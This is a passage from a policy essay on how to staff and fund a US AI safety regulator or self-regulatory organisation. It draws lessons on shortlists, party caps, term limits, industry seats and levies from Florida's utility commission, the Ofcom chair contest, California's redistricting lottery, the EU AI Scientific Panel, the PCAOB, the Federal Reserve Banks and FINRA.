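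The first appointments need separate rules because a new agency starts with every seat empty. Devins and Lewis point out that presidents accept commissions partly because they get to choose all the first members. For a commission created in 2027, Trump would nominate every member, although a Democratic Senate would have to approve them. The first terms must vary in length, perhaps from one year to five, so that they end at different times, and the president would want his own partisans in the longest ones. Congress could have the commissioners draw lots for the terms after confirmation, as the first US senators did in 1789.

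Five seats, with at most three members from one party and a fixed quorum of three, would suit ControlAI's commission better than a larger board. Seven seats would bring in more kinds of expertise and make it harder for a company to win over a majority, but they would require more confirmations from a slow Senate and more people who understand frontier models and don't depend on a developer. With terms of six or seven years and no reappointment, commissioners would not have to please the president to win a second term. The Federal Reserve's fourteen-year terms would be too long, because a commissioner's technical knowledge could be out of date long before she left.

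These choices could matter much less if Congress also creates the AI Security Board that ControlAI proposes. The board's experts would set the thresholds for licences and could order the shutdown of dangerous models. The proposal doesn't specify who would appoint the board, how long its members would serve or whether they would answer to the commissioners, and the party limit applies only to the commission. A president or developer who wanted control would first try to fill the board with allies. Congress could avoid this by making the board advisory and leaving thresholds and shutdown orders to the commissioners, or by applying the same rules on seats, parties and terms to both bodies.

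## Decide who draws up the shortlist

A party cap still leaves a president thousands of people to choose from, whereas a shortlist may leave only three. Whoever writes the shortlist can therefore largely determine who is appointed.

### How a list limits the person who chooses from it

Suppose ten people are qualified to lead a state's AI safety regulator. A nominating committee ranks them from most lenient to strictest, and the governor ranks them in the opposite order. If the committee must send three names, it sends its three favourites. The governor picks the strictest of them, who is the committee's third choice and the governor's eighth. A committee that must send n names for one seat never has to accept anyone below its nth choice, whatever the governor prefers.

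The committee loses this advantage as the list gets longer or the pool gets smaller. With seven names from the same ten people, the governor would get his fourth choice. If only four people were qualified, a list of three would leave out just one. The committee could regain its advantage by deciding who counts as qualified, so in a small field like AI safety the published criteria matter as much as the list.

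This assumes that the governor must choose from the list. Presidents have long treated laws that confine them to someone else's list as advice, because the Constitution gives them the power to nominate. A shortlist for a federal AI commission would therefore constrain the president only if senators refused to confirm anyone not on it. States can make a list binding on a governor, and an SRO can make its own list binding through its by-laws.

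### Florida's nominating council

Florida's Public Service Commission decides how much electricity companies may charge. Voters elected its members until the late 1970s, when the legislature switched to appointment by the governor from a list drawn up by a nominating council. The Florida Senate's *Florida Public Service Commission Nominating Council* (2023) gives the current rules. The Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate each choose six of the council's 12 members. Three of each leader's six must be sitting legislators, including one from the minority party. Council members and their spouses may not work for a regulated utility or own shares in one, except through a mutual fund.

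The council interviews applicants and sends the governor at least three names for each vacancy, so legislative leaders control the shortlist. If the governor doesn't choose one within 30 days, the council fills the seat itself. The Senate then votes, and if it rejects the appointee, the council starts again.

In January 2010 the commission turned down the utilities' requests, and by the end of that year four of its five members had lost their seats.

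| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2009 | David Klement and Steve Stevens replaced two sitting commissioners who were also on the list of six | Governor Charlie Crist |
| January 2010 | The commission rejected the two largest rate increases that utilities had ever requested in Florida | Commissioners |
| 27 April 2010 | Klement lost his confirmation vote 21–17 and Stevens lost his 23–14 | State Senate |
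| July 2010 | Nancy Argenziano and Nathan Skop applied to stay on but got no interview | Nominating council |
| End of 2010 | Argenziano's and Skop's terms ended | No further decision needed |

Foley & Lardner's *Utilities Regulation* covers Crist's choice, and the Florida Public Service Commission's *2010 Annual Report* confirms that four new commissioners were appointed that year. *Ousted PSC officials picking up the pieces* (Klas, 2010) reports Crist saying that Klement and Stevens were the only people on the list with no previous ties to the utilities or the commission. If so, the other four of the six people on the list had such ties.

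Klement and Stevens blamed the utilities' campaign money for their defeat. But Crist had also angered Republican leaders with his vetoes, and some Democrats objected that he had replaced a Black commissioner with a white one. Argenziano accused the council of taking orders from a business lobby, Associated Industries of Florida, whose president denied contacting any member about her. The council's chairman said the council wanted to end bickering on the commission (Florida Environments' *Argenziano, Skop ousted from Florida PSC*). Skop said the bickering came from his efforts to clean up ethical lapses, and that commissioners who do their job lose it.

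In 2012 the new commission approved a rate increase for Florida Power & Light over the objections of the state's consumer advocate, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a campaign group. The timing and the later decisions fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but nobody has proved the intent that the definition also requires. Dave Aronberg, a state senator who had served on the council for three years, acknowledged to Klas that the council could send the governor a stacked list.

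Argenziano and Skop could lose their seats this way only because they needed the council's approval for another term. A single, non-renewable term removes that threat, and would also suit an AI regulator for other reasons. It would not have protected Klement and Stevens, who had started work before the Senate voted on them.

Florida still uses this procedure. In October 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis picked Bobby Payne, a former state representative, and Ana Ortega, a regulatory official, from another list of six, according to WUWF's *Payne, Ortega picked for Florida Public Service Commission* (2025).

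### When a profession writes the list

Many US states choose judges in a similar way, which supporters call merit selection. In Missouri, where the method began, a commission of lawyers, laypeople and a judge sends the governor three names for each vacancy on the higher courts. The state's lawyers elect the lawyer members. The law professor Brian Fitzpatrick argued in *The Politics of Merit Selection* (2009) that this moves the politics of the choice into the lawyers' associations, whose members tend to be more liberal than the public, rather than removing it. He supported this with records from Missouri and Tennessee, where nominees leaned more towards the Democrats than he would have expected from the states' voters.

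Party leanings are a poor guide to how well someone judges cases, and lawyers may know better than voters who is competent. But Fitzpatrick's point applies more strongly to AI. Millions of people deal with lawyers, and the states license more than a million of them. Frontier AI has no comparable profession. If the law asked "AI experts" to choose some members of a nominating committee, the drafters would have to decide which body represents those experts. A scientific society whose members mostly work for developers would produce a different kind of list than a network of AI safety researchers would.

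### The British assessment panel and the Ofcom contest

British ministers appoint the heads of most regulators with advice from a panel. Under the Cabinet Office's *Governance Code on Public Appointments* (2025), the minister approves the job description and the panel's membership, which must include an official from the minister's department and an independent member. For the most important posts, the independent member must be experienced in senior recruitment and not politically active, and the minister has to consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments, a watchdog, before choosing that person. The department then advertises the job. The panel interviews candidates and sends the minister the names of everyone it finds "appointable", ranked only if the minister has asked for that.

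Ministers can also give the panel their views on candidates and ask it to reconsider whom to interview. They can appoint someone the panel has rejected if they consult the watchdog first and explain the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee. They can more easily reject every name and run the contest again.

The government did this in 2021 with the chair of Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms and was about to take on online safety. The culture department advertised the job in February and held interviews in late April, according to DCMS's *Chair* (2021). Prime Minister Boris Johnson reportedly favoured Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail* and a vocal critic of the BBC, but the panel reportedly turned him down. In May the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, asked for a second contest. Press Gazette's *Concern over ‘lack of clarity’ around Ofcom chair process*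 (2021) quotes a committee chairman complaining that the reason was unclear.

Peter Riddell, the watchdog at the time, examined the interview record. In a letter to that chairman, Riddell (2021) judged the panel's work robust and in line with the rules. He was worried that only nine people had applied, and thought press speculation about the likely winner had undermined efforts to attract a diverse field. He added that ministers had no duty to explain the rerun, and that in his five years they had always chosen a rerun rather than appoint a candidate whom a panel had rejected. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, defended the power to rerun contests. Gove (2021) wrote that ministers answer to Parliament for appointments, and that after a failed contest they should review the criteria, the panel and the advertising.

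Gove's principle is reasonable, since a panel can do its job well and still find nobody a minister can work with. But a minister who fails to get their preferred candidate and then changes the panel and criteria can also change the result. Institute for Government's *Can anyone chair Ofcom?* notes speculation that this was the purpose. When DCMS opened the new contest on 29 November, none of the original panellists remained. The department had also reworded the criteria, asking for a chair who would work "effectively" with the board instead of one "committed to working collegiately". That could be ordinary editing, though it would also help a combative candidate.

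Dacre had withdrawn ten days earlier. After the department reopened applications in January 2022, the job went to Michael Grade, a Conservative peer and former BBC chairman. Johnson did not get his reported favourite, but the rerun left Ofcom with an interim chair for more than a year and gave strong candidates a reason not to apply.

In 2021 ministers had to appoint a new panel for a rerun. The 2025 code lets them keep the old panel or appoint a new one, so a minister can still look for a friendlier panel or press the same people to change their minds. It would be safer if someone other than the minister chose the new panel and the criteria stayed the same. Nobody can easily check how often ministers use reruns. When asked in March 2025 how many times ministers had rejected a panel's advice and started again, the government replied that its system did not record this (Parallel Parliament's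 *Public Appointments* (2025)).

A fair panel also can't prevent the minister from having a conflict of interest. The Commissioner for Public Appointments (2025) found three breaches of the public appointments code in the choice of David Kogan to chair England's new football regulator. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had selected him without declaring that he had donated to her party leadership campaign (Markson, 2025).

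### California's vetoes and random draw

A commission of citizens draws California's electoral districts. The state fills the seats partly by lot, in a process the state auditor runs every ten years.

| Stage | Who decides | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Full applications | Auditor's office, which also checks for conflicts | Low thousands |
| Selection for interview | Panel of three independent auditors | 120 |
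| Finalists | The same panel | 60, with 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 others |
| Vetoes | Four legislative leaders, two from each party | 36, if the leaders use every veto |
| Random draw | State auditor | 8, with 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans and 2 others |
| Remaining seats | The eight commissioners already drawn | 14 in total |

The conflict checks cover people who have worked for the legislature in the past ten years, given a candidate more than $2,500 in one year, or been lobbyists or political appointees (Route Fifty, *In These States, (Almost) Anyone But Lawmakers Can Do Redistricting*, 2019). Each leader may strike two names from each group of 20 (Justia, *2021 California Code*, 2021). In the 2010 round, the leaders struck the maximum of 24 names, leaving 36 (*Citizens Redistricting Commission (CRC)*).

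If the leaders use every veto, a Democrat or Republican who survives has a one in four chance of being drawn, and anyone else has a one in six chance. A party leader can remove a candidate but can't put one in. A donor would therefore gain little by backing a particular person.

Vetoes can still make the pool less diverse. The USC Schwarzenegger Institute's *Redistricting Commission Diversity Report* found that the auditors' screening had increased racial and ethnic diversity, but the leaders' strikes noticeably reduced the number of Latino applicants before the draw. A draw for eight seats can also produce an unrepresentative group by chance. In 2020 it selected no Latinos, although about two in five Californians are Latino. The final stage corrected this, as the eight commissioners chose four Latinos among the last six members.

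Lotteries don't protect a commission's decisions from being overridden either. In November 2025 California's voters replaced the commission's congressional map with one drawn by the legislature, for use through the 2030 election.

### How the EU chose its AI Scientific Panel

The EU's AI Scientific Panel advises the AI Office on the most capable models, and a majority of its members can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous one. The European Commission filled the panel through an open call with published criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts. Each member state gets one to three places, provided a suitable person applies and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission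 must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models or measuring computing power. Candidates could not work for an AI provider or be under contract to one. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026. Suitable applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can fill vacancies without another competition.

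National governments had pushed for the country quotas, but Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, thought the quotas would get in the way of finding the best people. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he reported hundreds of applicants but doubted that states as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. The European Commission's published list of members includes at least one national of each of the 27 member states. Eleven of the 60 members come from outside the group that must fill four-fifths of the seats, one short of the limit. The quotas may have kept out some strong foreign applicants, although the list can't show how good the rejected applicants were.

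A more basic weakness is that the Commission wrote the criteria, chose the members, can dismiss those who break the rules, and receives their advice through its own AI Office. Outsiders can judge the chosen members against the published criteria, but they can't tell whether the Commission passed over candidates it found inconvenient. This matters less for an advisory panel than it would for commissioners who could license models.

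### Evidence that the selector matters

Florida and Ofcom are single cases, and other explanations fit both, but two studies give broader evidence. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared US states where voters elect utility regulators with states where politicians appoint them. They reasoned that people choose a governor mainly on issues like taxes and schools, so a governor can favor the utilities without losing many votes. A candidate for regulator has only utility regulation to run on. Electricity prices were lower in states with elected regulators, which fits this argument.

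This evidence is suggestive at best. Few states changed their method during the decades the study covers, so it mostly compares states that may differ in other ways. Low prices can also be a bad sign if they come from putting off maintenance. Voters would also find it harder to judge an elected AI regulator, because they see their electricity bill every month but can't see the result of a model test. Donors and party primaries would then do much of the shortlisting, as the $21 million fight over Alex Bores's House primary suggests.

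The Gujarat experiment that Wilf-Townsend cites is much stronger evidence, because the researchers chose at random which factories would come under the new rules. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. About half the factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The others got randomly assigned auditors on fixed fees, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

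Where factories hired their own auditors, the audits showed 7% of the factories breaking the limit on particulates (soot and dust), while independent checks found 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The difference held when researchers compared the same audit firms' work in both groups, which suggests that the terms of hiring mattered more than the auditors' character. Among factories under the new rules, pollution fell most at the dirtiest ones.

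The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Choosing a commissioner also differs from choosing an auditor, because a commissioner doesn't need the company's business next year.

### Adapting the four procedures to a small pool

A state that sets up an AI regulator could use a nominating committee like Florida's, but have different people choose its members. The governor, the attorney general and the legislative leaders of both parties could each pick some members, with none picking a majority and no legislators on the committee. Members don't need to be experts on frontier models, because people who have run safety tests in aviation, medicine or nuclear power can judge whether an AI specialist is rigorous, and they are much less likely to depend on AI companies for work. If about ten people are qualified, a shortlist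 of two or three names per seat would limit the governor's choice, but a list of seven hardly would.

Congress could let the Commerce Secretary appoint the chief model tester, and a British-style panel would suit that post. The Secretary could reject the whole shortlist once, but would have to publish a reason and keep the same criteria. A body outside the department, such as the National Academies of Sciences, could then choose the new panel. An open call would suit ControlAI's AI Security Board, provided the board is only advisory. The agency should let someone else write the criteria and should keep a reserve list, as the EU does.

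A lottery couldn't pick federal commissioners, because the president has to nominate them. It could pick a state's commissioners, but it would only be as good as the pool. Assume that 40 people pass the screening for a five-member commission, and that some of them have ties to a frontier developer through a past job, research money or shares. For a pool with T such people, the chance of drawing exactly k of them is

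C(T, k) × C(40 − T, 5 − k) ÷ C(40, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Adding the results for k = 3, 4 and 5 gives the chance that people with ties hold a majority.

| People with industry ties, out of 40 | Chance that they fill at least 3 of 5 seats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 24 | 69% |
| 30 | 91% |

If a group makes up most of the pool, its chance of getting a majority in the draw is even higher than its share of the pool. In a field where most experts have worked for a developer, 24 of the 40 people in the pool could plausibly have done so, which would give industry a majority more than two times in three. With a commission of seven, the chance would rise to 73%.

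Vetoes can make this worse, even when each side has the same number. Suppose developers strike six of the 16 people without industry ties, and safety campaigners strike six of the 24 with them. That leaves 28 people, 18 of them with ties, and the chance of an industry majority rises from 69% to 77%. If campaigners had all 12 vetoes and used them on people with ties, the chance would fall to 36%, but developers would reasonably object.

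California's separate groups solve the problem more directly. The auditor could draw two commissioners from the people with industry ties and three from the rest, so people with ties could not form a majority. This works only if ties are clearly defined and there are enough good candidates without them. Ties are also a poor predictor of votes, since someone who left a developer in protest would count the same as someone who hopes to go back.

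A lottery works better for decisions that come up often, because an unlucky draw affects only one decision. Suppose two auditors are drawn from the same 40 people to check each new model. If 24 of the 40 have ties, both auditors would have ties in about 35% of releases, but the chance of this happening to one company five times in a row is about one in 180. A state that draws an unlucky commission keeps it for years.

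## Decide how many seats industry may hold

Frontier developers know things that an AI safety regulator needs to know, such as which tests a model can cheat and what went wrong in unpublished training runs. Giving industry a seat on the regulator's board brings in some of that knowledge, but it also gives industry a vote. A governor who still works for a developer gains whenever the company does, through her pay, shares and promotion prospects. An outside official who hides a bad test result can hope for only a small share of what her silence is worth to the firm, while a governor employed by the firm already stands to gain through her job.

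There are still good reasons to give developers some seats. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues that an industry can write rules faster and more expertly than a government agency. He also expects developers to police each other, because every rule burdens some firms more than others and at least one rival will want it enforced. That is plausible for a rule on security against theft, for example, where one company may be well ahead. It is much less plausible for a rule that delays every developer, such as a long testing period before release, and industry governors would probably vote together against that.

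### Limits that Congress wrote for auditors and bankers

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned that its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The PCAOB writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its five full-time members. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, and if one of them is the chair, she must have stopped practising at least five years before her appointment. No member may take a share of an accounting firm's profits or receive pay from one, apart from fixed payments such as a pension.

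The law therefore guarantees that the board includes people who understand audits but can't outvote the other members. Congress could copy this for a federal AI commission by requiring that exactly two of the five commissioners have worked on frontier models. The rule would be harder to apply because AI developers, unlike accountants, don't hold a licence. It also does nothing to limit pressure from the officials who oversee the board. The SEC replaced all five PCAOB members at the end of 2017, when Jay Clayton chaired the SEC, and removed the PCAOB's next chair in 2021.

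The 12 Federal Reserve Banks, the regional arms of the US central bank, give bankers seats on their boards. The Reserve Banks supervise many of the commercial banks that own their shares. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors in three classes.

| Class | Seats | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Ties to banks | Vote on the Reserve Bank's president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Member banks | Member banks | Usually bankers | Not since 2010 |
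| B | 3 | Member banks | The public | May not work for a bank or sit on its board | Yes |
| C | 3 | The Board of Governors in Washington | The public | Same as Class B, and may not own bank shares | Yes |

Until 2010, all nine directors of a Reserve Bank voted on its president, who runs it day to day. After some Reserve Banks lent to their own directors' firms during the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act took that vote away from the three bankers on each board. The other six directors now choose the president, subject to the Federal Reserve Board's approval. The bankers kept their seats, so the Reserve Banks still hear from them, but they no longer help choose the head of their own supervisor.

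The reform left a gap because member banks still elect the three Class B directors, who make up half of the directors choosing the president. Barring industry's representatives from voting works better if industry doesn't also elect the directors who can still vote.

The Reserve Banks also show that a public director can suddenly become ineligible. Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Reserve Bank's board as a Class C director while sitting on the board of Goldman Sachs. When Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008, he no longer met the rules for his seat. He obtained a waiver, then resigned in May 2009 after reports that he had bought more Goldman shares in the meantime. On an AI board, a public governor who was also a director of a cloud company would face the same problem as soon as that company trained a frontier model.

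### How FINRA got its public majority

FINRA's public majority dates back to a scandal in the 1990s. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated brokerage firms and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of them traded. Dealers then quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when 12.5 cents was possible. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares therefore paid at least $125 extra.

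On 8 August 1996 the SEC settled an enforcement case against NASD (Release 34-37538). According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the SEC found that NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that Nasdaq's dealers had undue influence over how NASD regulated them. NASD agreed to 14 undertakings, including substantial independent public and non-industry representation in its governance and protection of its internal auditors from industry control.

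NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006 and merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm the next year to form FINRA. The by-laws the SEC approved for the merger divided the board between public and industry governors and reserved seven seats for firms of particular sizes (SEC, 2016).

Under the current rules, FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, made up of ten industry governors, the chief executive and public governors (FINRA, 2026). In January 2026 FINRA counted 12 public seats. Member firms elect only seven of the ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. In April 2026 there were 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones, so there was one seat for every 949 small firms and one for every 52 large ones. This gives large firms far more weight than a simple count of firms would, but it isn't necessarily unfair, because large firms have at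 least 500 registered staff and employ many more brokers each.

The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. A majority of the remaining governors decides whether a governor no longer fits the category she was chosen for. Industry governors therefore help choose the public governors and judge whether they still count as public.

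FINRA's board has a public majority, but its chair still comes from the industry. Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James, became chair in 2025, and Randall (2026) reports in *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* that the board reelected him in July 2026. By contrast, the 2020 law in which Congress recognised the horse-racing authority reserves five of the authority's nine board seats for people from outside the industry and requires the chair to be one of those five.

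### The November 2026 proposal to reverse it

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones, and the SEC published notice of the filing on 10 November. Bureaucracy Times reports that the board would shrink to 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. Public governors would hold 41.7% to 47.4% of the two groups' combined seats, down from about 54.5% now. Bureaucracy Times is a small outlet, but its figures are consistent, since the lower share is five of 12 seats and the higher is nine of 19.

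Because the chief executive votes, a one-seat lead is quite different from a two-seat lead. The table assumes that every governor and the chief executive vote, and that a motion needs a majority of the whole board.

| Board | Industry votes | Other votes | Votes needed to win | Extra votes a united industry needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA now | 10 | 12 public, 1 chief executive | 12 | 2 |
| FINRA proposal, 20 seats | 10 | 9 public, 1 chief executive | 11 | 1 |
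| FINRA proposal, 13 seats | 7 | 5 public, 1 chief executive | 7 | 0 |
| Horse-racing authority | 4 | 5 independent | 5 | 1 |

With a one-seat lead, industry governors could block anything but would need the chief executive or one public governor to pass a rule. With a two-seat lead, they could pass one alone. Industry could also hold majorities on the committees for executive matters, finance, nominations and regulatory policy. The nominations change may matter most, because an industry-led committee would propose the public governors and an industry-led board would appoint them. The public seats could gradually go to people the industry was comfortable with. Governors could also serve for nine consecutive years instead of six. The audit committee would keep its public majority and a public chair.

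FINRA argues that the board would work more efficiently, represent a wider range of firms and make better use of industry expertise. It also argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict behind the 1996 order. It points to other protections: professional staff decide on enforcement, members don't take part in independent adjudication, internal auditors check the organisation, and the SEC oversees it all.

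Some of this is persuasive. NASD owned a market whose dealers it was supposed to punish, and FINRA doesn't own one. But the SEC had also objected to dealers' influence over their regulator, and brokers would gain influence if they controlled the board. Staff control of enforcement protects against that influence in individual cases, but less so over time, because the board chooses the chief executive who runs the staff. Efficiency is a reason for a smaller board, but not for one led by industry. A 13-seat board could just as easily have seven public governors and five from industry.

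Critics of FINRA disagree about what is wrong with it. Before this filing, Stoltmann and Edwards argued in *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA's structure already let the industry exert substantial control, even though FINRA described itself as independent. Stoltmann was then president of PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors. Burton (2017), in *Reforming FINRA*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called FINRA neither a true self-regulator nor a government agency, and complained that it lacks the due process and transparency normally expected of regulators. An industry majority would not fix this lack of accountability.

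A bill from Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, would transfer FINRA's rule-writing, examinations and enforcement to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes the head of a financial technology firm who says brokers and advisers would all prefer this because the SEC has fewer rules. One executive can't speak for a whole industry, but his comment suggests that firms may prefer to abolish their self-regulatory organization rather than capture it if the agency supervising it is weaker.

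The SEC had not ruled on the filing when Bureaucracy Times published its article on 23 November. The SEC normally has to decide within 45 days of publishing a proposed rule change, but it can extend the process to about eight months, so it may not decide until the summer of 2027. FINRA has separately applied for relief from the 1996 undertaking on the board's composition.

FINRA can ask for all this because its seat balance is set by its by-laws and an SEC order, both of which the SEC can relax without Congress. The limits at the PCAOB, the Reserve Banks and the horse-racing authority are in statutes. Everyone involved in a scandal may have retired thirty years later, so an AI law should state the balance itself instead of leaving it to by-laws.

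### What the AI proposals say about the board

Thomas proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026, and within a few months others with more power had adopted the idea. Google published a version in June, calling the body a "FARO". Demis Hassabis's essay and the Treasury-backed plan followed in July. Thomas points out that the proposals gave little detail about the institution, such as who would sit on its board.

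| Proposal | Who would sit on the board | Who would pay | Who would supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Independent technical experts | Industry | Federal government |
| Treasury-backed plan | Not settled in public; Wall Street and Silicon Valley would have a larger role in setting standards | Not settled | SEC |
| Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy | Reserved seats for allied governments and public interest groups | Non-industry money for standards, industry money for shared testing tools | Would accept the SEC |
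| Thomas | Independent governors, two or three ahead of elected industry governors | A levy on companies that supply computing power | A new agency in the Commerce Department, built from parts of CAISI |

Hassabis's board would formally have no seats for developers, though its experts could still have industry ties. Thomas doubts that governors need to be eminent scientists. Technical staff would draft the rules and enforcement staff would test the models, so the board would mostly approve rules and settle disputes. He thinks that job calls for judgement, political skill and a willingness to challenge people, and he compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. Choosing governors for these qualities would also widen the pool of candidates.

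Thomas also considers which agency should supervise an SRO. The SEC has the most experience with SROs, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He doesn't think the agency's formal independence matters, because after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the head of almost any agency. In his design, independence comes from the SRO's board. Its members serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.

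Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, put less trust in boards. Two of them held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST. They warn of "composition drift" at FINRA, in which the public governors' interests change and the board drifts away from the public's priorities. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and ten from industry. If two of the public governors came to vote regularly with industry, industry would have the 12 votes it needs, even though the board would still have a public majority on paper.

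A proposed solution is to divide the work among different institutions. One would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without any money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks, so that different testers' results could be compared. Public interest organisations would run the tests, for example by pairing the security expertise of the research institute RAND with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

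Under this plan, a developer that won over the toolmakers still couldn't change the safety standard. The plan's weak point is that the paper doesn't say who would fund the standards work. If Congress funded it, the standards would depend on annual spending decisions. If a foundation did, the foundation might depend on a donor who had made a fortune in AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants government to have the final say in setting and enforcing standards, whoever contributes to them. It notes that developers have backslid on their voluntary safety commitments over the past year. Thomas's design partly meets this demand, because the supervising agency could order the SRO to propose a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed to respond properly. Without that threat, he thinks, the SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that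 satisfied the law and then stop.

### Giving industry a veto over public governors

Thomas wants public governors whom the industry respects, so he would require each candidate to win majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. A nominating committee with an independent majority would send the candidates to the board.

On a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, the balance FINRA has now, a successor to a public governor whose term has ended needs six votes from the 11 remaining public governors and six from the 10 industry governors. If five industry governors refuse, the candidate fails even if the other 16 governors all support her. Fewer than a quarter of the board can therefore block any candidate for a public seat.

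Repeated refusals could also end the public majority. If public governors served five-year terms that ended at an even pace, two or three of their 12 seats would open each year. Two unfilled vacancies would leave the sides level at ten each, and a third, about 15 months into the dispute, would give industry more votes. FINRA avoids empty seats by letting governors stay until a successor qualifies. Under Thomas's rule, that would let five industry governors keep a public governor they liked by rejecting everyone nominated to replace her.

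The industry veto is still useful because it stops a like-minded group of public governors from choosing all their own successors. A weaker check would do the same without letting industry keep seats empty. The nominating committee could send two names for each public seat. The industry governors could strike one, for example someone they thought reckless, and the public governors would then appoint the other or ask for a new pair.

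Thomas would also let the supervising agency veto candidates, without requiring it to confirm them. A candidate would join the board if the agency did nothing. This protects the board from a slow agency but not from a hostile one, because a president could have every candidate vetoed. To limit this, the law could allow only one veto per vacancy.

Thomas prefers electing industry governors to giving each developer a seat, partly because the board would become too large if every developer had one. With six developers on the board, it would take eight or nine independent governors to outnumber them by two or three. With 12 developers, the board would have 26 or 27 members. Elections also make it harder for one company to push through rules that suit only itself.

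But elections can let an alliance of firms take every industry seat. If seven developers each vote on all five industry seats, four that vote together can win all five. Under the double-approval rule, they would also control the veto over public governors. FINRA limits this by reserving seats for firms of different sizes. An AI law could reserve two of the five seats for developers outside the largest few, which would also give start-ups a say.

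Based on these lessons, a sensible board for an AI SRO would have nine voting members, three from industry and six public governors. The chief executive could attend without a vote. A united industry would need to win over a third of the public governors (two of six) to get a majority, compared with a sixth at FINRA (two of 12). Industry governors would have no vote on the chief executive or the head of testing, just as bankers have no vote on the Reserve Banks' presidents.

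### Who pays for the regulator

Companies that pay for a regulator can influence it without holding a seat. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI regulator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. The company selling a bond chose and paid the agency that rated it, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a more generous one.

Before 2002, the accountants' professional association funded the Public Oversight Board, a private body that oversaw auditors. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether audit firms were independent of their clients, and the association's section for firms that audited public companies refused to pay for them. Congress instead funded the PCAOB mostly through a fee that public companies must pay in proportion to their market value, so the audit firms it inspects can't cut off that money.

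FINRA still relies largely on fees from the firms it regulates. It conducts thousands of examinations a year, and moving this work into the SEC would require public money. An SRO that could spend fines freely would have a reason to punish firms for the revenue. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget, restricts their use and publishes a report on how it spends them (FINRA, 2026).

Voluntary funding could make an AI regulator dependent on the companies it regulates. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million. If the largest developer contributed 40% of that and then withdrew, the regulator would lose the money for 80 engineers. The risk of that loss could influence the regulator even if the developer never threatened to withdraw.

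Thomas would instead charge companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. If those customers spent $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would cover the 200 engineers. The levy would also cover foreign models run on American computers, and no single developer would pay a large share directly. However, some of the largest suppliers, including Google, also build frontier models. The law would limit what they could gain by lobbying by setting a minimum and a maximum rate. But the supervising agency would approve the budget, so a president who wanted a less active regulator could still keep the rate near the minimum.

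According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC proposed on 20 November to take control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trading in US markets that FINRA and the stock exchanges run jointly. The SEC would pay its own costs from money that Congress appropriates. It concluded that spreading control over 29 organisations had made the system hard to run. Public funding removes the companies' influence but gives politicians influence instead. Hundreds of employees left the SEC in 2025, and The Daily Upside reports doubts about whether the agency could take on FINRA's work.

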